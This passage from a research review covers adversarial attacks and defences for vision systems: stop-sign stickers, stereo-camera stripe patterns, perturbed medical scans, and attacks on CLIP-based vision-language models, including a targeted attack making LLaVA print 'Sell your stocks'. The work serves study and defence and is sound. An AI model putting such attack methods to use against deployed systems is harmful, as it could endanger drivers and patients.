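The SegFormer lost little accuracy in the clean squares of the image, whereas noise in one part of the image made the convolutional networks label other parts less accurately. In areas covered by heavy artificial snow, the SegFormer had no advantage over DeepLabV3.

The adversarial test reversed the ranking. The attacker could change only a small square at the centre of the image, by at most 16/255 or 32/255 per colour value. With a square of 100 × 100 pixels, a SegFormer's accuracy in the rest of the image fell from 73% to 25% at the 16/255 limit and to 17% at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone lost much less accuracy. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which lets the network use clean regions to interpret damaged ones but also lets a small altered region affect predictions across the whole image.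 The explanation also fits PSPNet, a convolutional network that summarises the whole scene in one of its stages, which lost much of its accuracy when the square grew to 200 × 200 pixels.

These figures come from a repeated attack. After each run, the evaluator drops the pixels already flipped from the attack's target and attacks the rest through the same square. A pixel counts as wrong if any run flipped it. With five runs instead of one, the SegFormers' relative loss of accuracy rose from about 60% to about 95%. The combined result shows which pixels an attacker could flip, but a car would never face all of these errors in one frame because they come from separate images.

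Averaging the outputs of a SegFormer and a convolutional network, with a mixing weight of 0.4, kept most of the resistance to the attack and improved performance under noise. The paper's formula applies that weight to one network, but its discussion of the results implies the other, so an engineer would have to repeat the experiment to use the figure. The 2026 journal version, by Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues in *Pattern Recognition*, keeps the main finding. That finding matters for choosing a network because a manufacturer that tested only noise and snow would prefer the design that a hostile patch damages most.

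### From wrong labels to a wrong manoeuvre

A wrong label affects driving only through later stages of software. These first group pixels or boxes into objects, follow them from frame to frame and estimate their distance. A planner then decides whether to brake or steer. Each stage can remove an error or prolong it. For example, object tracking typically keeps a detection for up to three seconds, so the planner may still account for a pedestrian the model misses in one frame, and a false pedestrian can persist in the same way.

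Cars on sale are closed systems, so researchers can measure the combined effect of these stages only from outside. The largest such test of sign attacks is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, including one that recognised both.

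The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: RP2 and two later ones, SIB and FTE. Since they had no access to the cars' software, they computed the stickers using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove each car past the signs three times at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

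Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 failed in every run and two succeeded in every run, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for transfer between research models. FTE's designers had reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed against all four tested here.

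An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). All the tests took place in good light and at walking pace or slightly faster. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. The low success rate is therefore good evidence that published stickers do not work on most cars, but weak evidence about any particular car.

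### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory was part of the reason. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, so these cars evidently store a sign and its position until they have passed it.

This makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the car could recognise and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f. Hiding the sign requires success every time, while faking one requires a single success:

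hiding: fᵐ  faking: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. Earlier papers averaged the success rate over all frames and would have reported 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula, with a different f for each distance, to white-box attacks on research detectors:

| Attack | Frames in which the sign is hidden | Worst 5-metre stretch | Estimated success over the approach |
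|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a car that stores detections needs to detect the sign in only one frame. SIB's attack for faking a sign had an estimated success rate of 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for its attack for hiding one.

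The estimates depend on how quickly a car stores a sign, and Wang and colleagues could establish only that this takes at most one second. Over 30 metres at 25 mph, m is about 3 if storing takes a second and over 50 if it takes a twentieth of a second, so they averaged over that range. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each moment is independent, but a sticker that works in one frame probably works in the next, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formula implies.

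The attacks on the road probably failed because most stickers computed on a public detector did not transfer to the cars' own networks. Memory does not explain the failures, since the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled did have it. An attacker with a copy of a car's network might do much better. Eykholt and colleagues considered such access realistic because attackers can reconstruct models, but Wang and colleagues say that nobody has a general way to do so for commercial sign recognition.

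### A striped pattern that triggers the brakes

A false obstacle may also need to appear only briefly to cause harm. Many robots and some cars judge distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions and matches points between them. The distance to a point is

Z = F·B/s

where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the two lenses and s is the shift of the point between the pictures. With F = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a car 12 metres ahead has a shift of 7 pixels. If its rear carries stripes that repeat every 7 pixels, each stripe matches its neighbour just as well. The software may then choose a shift of 14 and place the car at 6 metres.

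*DoubleStar* (2021) exploited false matches by shining projectors at the two lenses of a stereo camera, so that the software mistook two separate light spots for one nearby object. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over the estimated distance, without gradients or machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combined stereo with lidar were also vulnerable.

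The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled test site. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The project's leader, Sara Rampazzi, says in the article that the error can also occur naturally, and a striped fence can cause it.

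This is the most complete chain from a visual pattern to a dangerous manoeuvre in these studies, but we can't tell from one framework's response how often production cars would brake. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed a new one, which checks for several equally good matches and, if it finds them, suppresses the doubtful distance estimate. Other researchers have had only a few weeks to attack this defence.

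### What the standards ask for

Car makers divide these problems among several standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, as with the striped fence. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for the manufacturer to derive safety requirements for the AI component from its job in the car, and to support a safety argument with evidence about the data, design and tests.

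ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so a manufacturer that cites an AutoAttack or SEA result has to explain which road hazard the result is relevant to.

### Whether small ℓ∞ budgets matter on the road

The ℓ∞ test lets an attacker change every pixel in the image by up to 8/255, a limit that is hard to match to a real attacker. Anyone who can change every pixel already controls the camera's output and could replace the whole image. A roadside attacker using a sticker can completely change the pixels it covers, but no others. The test doesn't cover stickers, stripes, or signs bearing instructions for a vision-language model. Certified patch defences come closer, but they cover one square patch, not a set of stickers spread over a sign.

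The experiments do not support using ℓ∞ scores as a substitute. Nesti and colleagues' strongest digital patches had no effect in the simulator, and the stereo attack needed no optimised perturbation. A model with a high score can even be less safe, since the PSPNets that Halmosi and colleagues found partly robust were much less accurate on ordinary street scenes.

Small perturbation budgets are still useful for finding faults during development. They take few resources to test, and the experiment with the central square exposed a weakness in SegFormers that tests with noise and snow had not revealed. A network that fails at 1/255 has almost no margin, so it is worth testing with printed patches. The result does not show how often a car would miss a stop sign or brake unnecessarily. To estimate that, an evaluator has to drive complete approaches at road speed, with patterns optimised for the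 car's own software, and count the wrong manoeuvres.

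## 2018 to 2026: medical imaging

Medical scans travel through a hospital as digital files, so anyone who can edit a file can apply the kind of small perturbation used in the ℓ∞ test, whereas a roadside attacker has to work through a camera. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) also point out that because hospitals take images from standard positions with standard exposures, a medical attack does not have to survive changes of angle and light, as a sticker on a stop sign does.

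### Three diagnostic classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues built three binary classifiers for tasks on which neural networks had matched doctors. The tasks were detecting diabetic retinopathy (a disease of the retina) in photographs of the back of the eye, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. Each classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the medical images.

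They ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255 on a 0–1 colour scale. They also used EOT to make adversarial patches that work on any image, and as a control they pasted in an ordinary medical image that the classifier labelled with high confidence. For the transfer attacks, they computed the changes on a separately trained network of the same design. The classifiers had no defence, and their accuracy was:

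| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

With only two possible answers, an accuracy of 0% means the attacker can choose the diagnosis for every patient. The transfer tests favoured the attacker because both networks had the same architecture. Finlayson and colleagues consider this setup realistic, since nearly all successful medical classifiers start from one of a few public networks pretrained on ImageNet.

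### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine offers the financial motives that driving mostly lacks. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to diagnosis codes, and some doctors and hospitals already choose the codes that pay most. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation before paying.

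A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer had checked his skin images with a classifier, he could have perturbed them until the classifier indicated that surgery was needed. A drug company could alter the scans in a trial so that tumours seemed to shrink, and an insurer could alter eye images to hide mild disease and avoid paying for operations.

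A fraudster could also submit another patient's scan, but retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the substitution by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones or searching for duplicates. A small perturbation passes both checks because it leaves the identifying features in place. If the fraudster perturbs only borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree, a human reviewer would have trouble proving the classifier wrong.

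All of these cases are hypothetical. They also depend on insurers and regulators basing decisions solely on a classifier's output, or at least giving it a lot of weight.

### Easier to attack, apparently easier to detect

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) repeated the three tasks with much smaller perturbation limits. At a limit of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to zero on the retinal images and X-rays and to 0.4% on the skin images. They concluded that medical classifiers are much easier to attack than classifiers of ordinary photographs, for which they said attacks often need more than 8/255.

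The 8/255 figure is not directly comparable with the medical results because it comes from targeted attacks on natural images, where the attacker has to reach one particular label among many. The medical attacks only had to push an image across the boundary between two classes. Croce and colleagues' segmentation tests showed that undefended networks for ordinary photographs can also fail at 1/255.

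Ma and colleagues offered two explanations for why medical images are easier to attack than photographs. The first is that biological texture fills much of a medical image, which makes the network's output sensitive to changes over a large area. The second, which they gave more weight, is that a network designed for ImageNet is too complex for a simple medical task and learns a loss that rises steeply around each image. Their plots show a steeper loss around medical images than around photographs, but every classifier they attacked was a ResNet-50, so they did not test whether a smaller network would resist attacks better. Their advice to use smaller networks also needs further tests before it is applied to adversarial training, because Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks could not learn to be robust.

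Ma and colleagues then trained detectors on the classifiers' internal features, and these seemed to work very well. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing. One detector, which measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images from the same class, had an AUC above 99% against all four attacks on all three datasets. On natural images, similar detectors often score below 80% against some attacks.

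They traced the difference to which parts of the image the network relied on. In a photograph of a cat, an attack moved the network's attention from the ear to the face. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the disease, so the internal features became obvious outliers.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) found that detectors scoring near 99% on retinal images and chest X-rays did far worse against attacks that were, as earlier detectors had.

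### Measuring damage to organs and tumours

Medical researchers mostly score outlines of organs and tumours with the Dice score:

Dice = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN have the same meanings as in IoU. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels, of which 80 are correct. Dice is 160/(160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80, while IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. The two scores always rank a pair of outlines for the same object in the same order, since Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Dice is higher unless the outline is perfect or misses the object completely.

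Healthy tissue that the network correctly leaves unmarked does not count towards the score, so a large background cannot raise the score for a small tumour. An average over many organs can still be high when the network misses one of them, much as pooled mIoU can be high when the network misses small objects.

### CT and MRI volumes

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and volumetric networks label it in blocks of volume elements, or voxels. The benchmark *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) extended AutoAttack to these networks. The largest comparison, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024), covered six networks and four datasets: two of abdominal CT scans, one of heart MRI scans (ACDC) and one of head and neck tumours (Hecktor). Its blocks measured 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, so a network made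 about 885,000 decisions per block.

Of the six networks, two were convolutional, two used transformers, and two added Mamba layers, which pass information along a sequence with less computation than attention. Malik and colleagues attacked all six with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD and CosPGD at 8/255. They also used VAFA, which alters the frequencies in a scan, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. It divides the scan into cubes and discards frequency information in a way that lowers the Dice score. VAFA limits the size of the change differently, so its results do not correspond to an ℓ∞ limit.

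The paper reports the Dice points lost under attack. Subtracting them from the scores without an attack gives the remaining scores out of 100. BTCV is the smaller of the two abdominal datasets, with 30 scans.

| Network | BTCV, no attack | BTCV, PGD | BTCV, VAFA | ACDC, no attack | ACDC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet (convolutional) | 75.7 | 32.1 | 19.5 | 85.5 | 21.4 |
| SegResNet (convolutional) | 80.8 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 89.7 | 20.4 |
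| UNETR (transformer) | 72.5 | 48.0 | 26.7 | 76.4 | 22.3 |
| SwinUNETR (transformer) | 78.1 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 84.2 | 21.7 |
| UMamba-B (Mamba) | 78.4 | 30.1 | 16.7 | 88.2 | 25.0 |
| UMamba-E (Mamba) | 77.1 | 29.5 | 16.5 | 80.9 | 25.0 |

Malik and colleagues concluded that transformers are the most robust and, in their abstract, called Mamba networks the most vulnerable. But SegResNet had the largest average loss over all datasets and attacks, at 47.0 points, compared with 34.2 for UNETR.

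The networks' scores after the attacks give much weaker support for any ranking. On the heart scans, PGD reduced every network to between 20 and 25 points, so UNETR lost fewer points mainly because it started with a lower score. On the head and neck tumours, all six networks scored 33 to 35 after PGD. If that score averages the background with the two tumour classes, a network that missed every tumour would still get about 33.

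The transformers kept more of their score under PGD on abdominal scans, but the attack may have been too weak. On BTCV, a single FGSM step lowered UNETR's score by 21.6 points, and 20 steps of PGD lowered it by only 24.5. For SegResNet, the drop grew from 20.9 points with FGSM to 60.7 with PGD. The small difference for UNETR suggests that PGD got stuck, and the VAFA attack lowered its score to 26.7. Testing with an ensemble of attacks like SEA would show how much of the transformers' advantage is real.

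VAFA also transferred between networks far better than PGD. On BTCV, perturbations computed on UNet lowered the other five networks' scores by an average of 43.4 points with VAFA and 1.3 with PGD. Most of VAFA's damage came from low frequencies, which are broad changes in brightness. VAFA transferred poorly on the tumour dataset, where it lowered the other networks' scores by 8.4 points, compared with 12.7 for FGSM. The networks in each pair were trained on the same dataset, so an attacker without the hospital's training scans would probably do worse.

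Malik and colleagues also report that SAM-Med3D, a network trained on a large collection of scans, lost fewer points than the others. This result comes only from transferred perturbations, so it shows little about how SAM-Med3D would withstand a white-box attack.

*Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023), which introduced VAFA, also proposed training on VAFA's perturbations and claimed better robustness to both voxel and frequency attacks. Malik and colleagues describe the attacks in that study as white-box. Adversarial training adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass, so an attack that uses the retrained network's gradients already takes the defence into account. Such an attack can still be too weak, as the attacks on DDC-AT were.

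### Cleaning an ultrasound image

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, tested attackers with much less information. Their attacker could send the network up to 500 images per clip and see the predicted outlines, but not the probabilities or the weights. The target was a U-Net trained to outline thyroid nodules, with 31 nodules kept for testing.

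One attack imitates speckle, the grainy noise in every ultrasound image, and concentrates it around the edge of the predicted nodule. The other disturbs the middle frequencies, which hold much of the tissue texture. Both search random settings for the one that lowers Dice most. The speckle attack kept the image closer to the original overall than the frequency attack did, but its largest change to a pixel averaged 0.27, or about 69/255, far beyond the usual ℓ∞ budget.

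Dietrich and McShannon then tried three ways of cleaning the input. Random preprocessing averages the network's predictions over five randomly resized and blurred copies. Denoising applies a fixed blur and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The random ensemble uses five copies with shifts, noise and changes of brightness, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority. The mean Dice scores were:

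| Images | No defence | Random preprocessing | Denoising | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Speckle attack | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Frequency attack | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

All three defences recovered some of the loss from the speckle attack, but none recovered more than 36%. None had a statistically significant effect on Dice under the frequency attack. Most of the damage would not have shown up in pixel accuracy, which the speckle attack lowered only from 0.95 to 0.92.

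Dietrich and McShannon computed every perturbation on the undefended network and then passed it through each of the three defences. They call this realistic because a hospital may add a defence without telling the attacker. However, their attacker works by querying the system. Once the hospital had installed the cleaning step, every new query would pass through it, and the same search would adapt to the defence even if the attacker did not know about it. The recovered points therefore apply only to images made before the defence was installed. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that adaptive attacks or more queries could do more damage.

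### Attackers in the hospital, or fragile networks

The practical importance of these results depends partly on who could alter a scan. Finlayson and colleagues list people with legitimate access, including doctors, trial companies and insurers, and describe an imaging pipeline with many points where someone could interfere. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) argues that attackers are more likely to choose small perturbations than other kinds of tampering, because the perturbations are certain to look realistic and do not change the image unpredictably.

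Ma and colleagues are more sceptical. They expect very little effect on the diagnosis where experts are involved, because an invisible perturbation does not mislead a doctor who looks at the same scan. The objection is good when a doctor reads every image independently, but weaker when a network decides alone. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first image-based system that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

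A hospital may get more protection against tampering from its record-keeping than from a robust network. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner store a hash, a short code computed from the file, as soon as it takes the image. Any later change to the file, however small, would produce a different hash. The hash would not protect against an adversarial patch stuck on the lens, because the patch is in the image before the scanner computes the hash.

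Other researchers treat the attack as a stress test that is useful even if nobody tampers with scans. *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) cites earlier work in which adversarial examples were better than other tests at finding a network's limits.

Malik and colleagues' results give this view only limited support. Random Gaussian noise lowered their networks' Dice scores by 0.7 to 2.3 points on average, depending on the dataset, while PGD lowered them by 39 to 62. Ordinary noise is very unlikely to produce the failures that PGD causes. The speckle attack is closer to a natural fault, since it found damaging images by random search within 500 tries, but it also placed the noise where it would do the most damage. To show that adversarial tests predict ordinary failures, researchers would have to compare networks' scores under attack with their errors on scans from other hospitals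 and machines.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft recommends what manufacturers should include in an application to market a device with AI functions, and how to design, develop, deploy and maintain such devices. The recommendations are not binding, and in July 2026 the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft, "Not for implementation".

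Earlier in 2026, the FDA placed the final version on its lower-priority B-list. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA has finished a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on changes that a manufacturer plans in advance for an AI device. Retraining a network on attacked images could be one such change.

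The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which fits the stress-test view, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes a hacker better than a doctor who perturbs his own patients' scans. The article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Like the car standards, it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

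These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices that need an outside body's approval.

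## 2023 to 2026: pretrained vision encoders and vision-language models

Perturbations computed on one medical classifier often fooled another because both had started from the same kind of pretrained network. Many newer systems have even more in common, because their engineers build on the output of a large pretrained image encoder and leave its weights unchanged. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

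CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. To classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification, an engineer writes a sentence t_k for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and compares the directions:

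f_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

CLIP predicts the class with the highest cosine. It usually divides the cosines by 0.01 before the softmax, so small differences in cosine can produce large differences in probability. Cosines of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 for "stop", "speed limit" and "give way" become logits of 27, 25 and 20, and "stop" gets a probability of 0.88. An attacker who reduces the gap between "stop" and "speed limit" by just over 0.02 changes the predicted label.

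A vision-language model passes the encoder's output to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, use the same CLIP encoder with different language models. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed perturbations on each model at 4/255 and tested them on the other. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. Perturbations computed on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3, and those computed on OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's from 115.5 to 25.5. An attacker who downloads the public encoder can therefore damage systems that use it without access to their other parts.

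### When the output is text

The encoder is a differentiable network, so gradients, ℓ∞ budgets, PGD and adversarial training carry over from classifiers. Even AutoAttack runs unchanged on zero-shot classification. For a model that writes text, the evaluator has to choose a new loss and decide what counts as an error. The usual loss is the negative log-probability of a reference answer, but a question can have several correct answers, and a model attacked to suppress one may give another.

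Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 steps of APGD against several reference answers in turn. They dropped images whose score had already fallen below a threshold and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision. For visual question answering, they added targeted attacks. These attacks reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B on VQAv2 from 74.5% to 0.0% with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

A later test of the 13-billion-parameter version, which uses the same type of encoder, gave a very different picture. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked it and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD on 500 VQAv2 questions:

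| Budget (of 255) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The attack was almost certainly too weak. It took only 5 steps at 2/255 and 30 at the largest budget. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any one annotator's answer or was contained in it. For example, "red and white bus" would pass where one person had written "red". LLaVA kept 51.4% even at 255/255, where the attacker can erase the picture completely. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, so the floor is above zero, but an evaluator would need to measure it with blank images. Llama's accuracy rose between 8/255 and 128/255, although the margin of error of 3 to 4 points could account for that.

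Fox and colleagues emphasise that Llama lost fewer points than LLaVA, particularly at large budgets. But Llama started well below the 75.2% that Meta reports for it on the full dataset, a gap Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up, such as the prompt format. At 8/255, Llama's score fell by 23% relative to its starting value, and LLaVA's fell by 10%. The experiment shows that short attacks can degrade both models, but it gives no good reason to prefer either one.

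### When the output is a mask

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and outlines the object there. It doesn't label the object, so an attacker can't aim for a wrong class. *Attack-SAM* (2023), the first study of attacks on SAM, set removing the mask as the basic goal. SAM scores every pixel and includes those above zero in the mask, so the attacker has to push the scores inside the object below zero. FGSM and PGD could do this with a suitable loss. The study also examined whether an attacker could make SAM produce any mask they chose.

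The prompt creates a second problem for attackers, who may not know where the user will click. *Attack-SAM* showed that an attack can succeed without this knowledge. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) made the goal more explicit by trying to defeat segmentation everywhere within a region the attacker chooses. *Robust SAM* (2025) looked for perturbations that transfer between prompt types, such as from points to boxes, and reported higher success rates than earlier attacks on SAM and its successor, SAM 2.

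Early results suggested that an attacker needed the weights of the Segment Anything Model (SAM). According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023), *Attack-SAM* found the model vulnerable to white-box attacks but relatively robust to black-box ones. A year later, the region-level attack produced transferable perturbations, although its evidence comes mainly from SAM variants prompted with points.

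*Robust SAM* also proposes a defence that trains very few parameters. It factors each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ and adjusts only Σ, which holds the singular values, the amounts by which the matrix stretches its input along different directions. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, this leaves 1,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million, which limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Evaluating the defence requires the same long attacks as evaluating any other adversarially trained segmentation network.

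### Fine-tuning the encoder: TeCoA and FARE

Because many systems share one encoder, a defender could protect them all by replacing it. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, does this with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet. It treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier and updates the image encoder to minimise

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(f_y(z)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(z)) )

Here z is the perturbed image and y is the correct class. PGD finds z, as in Mądry and colleagues' method. The text embeddings stay fixed during this search.

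Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this loss. It uses only the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training can distort the embeddings of anything else. It also depends only on cosines, which do not change with an embedding's length. A language model receives the embedding with its length intact, and after TeCoA that length may differ from those the language model was trained on.

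Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, and trains the new one to minimise

L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖₂²

The loss pulls the embedding of every perturbed image towards the original embedding of the clean one. The set of allowed perturbed images includes the clean image itself, so a small loss also means that the new encoder embeds clean images almost as before. An engineer can therefore insert it into an existing system without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues also linked the loss to classification by proving that if the embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 2d divided by the image embedding's length. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the change is at most 0.1. The bound does not certify the trained encoder's robustness,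 because PGD may miss the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest.

They trained both methods for two passes through ImageNet, at about 0.2% of the computing cost of training CLIP. With each encoder in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the results were:

| Encoder and training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
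| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

The captioning results are CIDEr scores on COCO, and the questions are from VQAv2. FARE's advantage is clearest on clean images. Under attack, it still leads on captioning. On questions, the two methods differ by about a point, which is too little to matter with 500 test images.

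Fine-tuning worked best against an attacker who wants one exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA print six chosen sentences, including "Sell your stocks" and a link to a website, on 25 images each. They used 10,000 APGD steps per image because an attack of 500 steps was much less successful. With the original encoder, every attempt succeeded, even at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts succeeded at 4/255. Fine-tuning helped less against untargeted attacks, where the FARE encoder still lost more than half of its correct answers at 4/255. In a car or a medical system, a wrong answer may be dangerous even if the attacker cannot choose it.

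LLaVA's clean performance also fell with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. On an object hallucination test, where the model decides whether a named object is in the picture, its F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) dropped from 84.5 to 76.3.

In zero-shot classification at 4/255, the FARE encoder averaged 32.4% robust accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 31.9% for TeCoA and 0.0% for the original CLIP. On one of these datasets, PCAM, which contains tissue images with two possible labels, FARE scored 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% under attack, about what a classifier would score by giving every image the same label. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA average 31.0% and 30.9%. A classifier that always gives the same label is unaffected by attacks but useless for diagnosis, so robust accuracy on a two-class medical task means little unless clean accuracy is well above 50%.

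### ATAC: accuracy that rises under attack

Defences that work at test time avoid even this limited retraining. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, correct CLIP's embedding instead of the image. Their method rests on an observation about small changes such as rotation, which barely move the embedding of a clean image but partly undo an attack. For each image x it works as follows:

1. Make five altered copies, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction.
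2. Subtract each copy's embedding from that of x, which gives five drift vectors.
3. Average the drifts and compute the mean cosine between each drift and the average.
4. If this mean exceeds 0.85, add seven times the average drift to the embedding of x. Otherwise leave the embedding alone.

The method averaged 80.9% accuracy on 13 datasets under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, but only 60.2% on clean images. This is a clear warning sign, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the true robust accuracy cannot exceed the clean accuracy.

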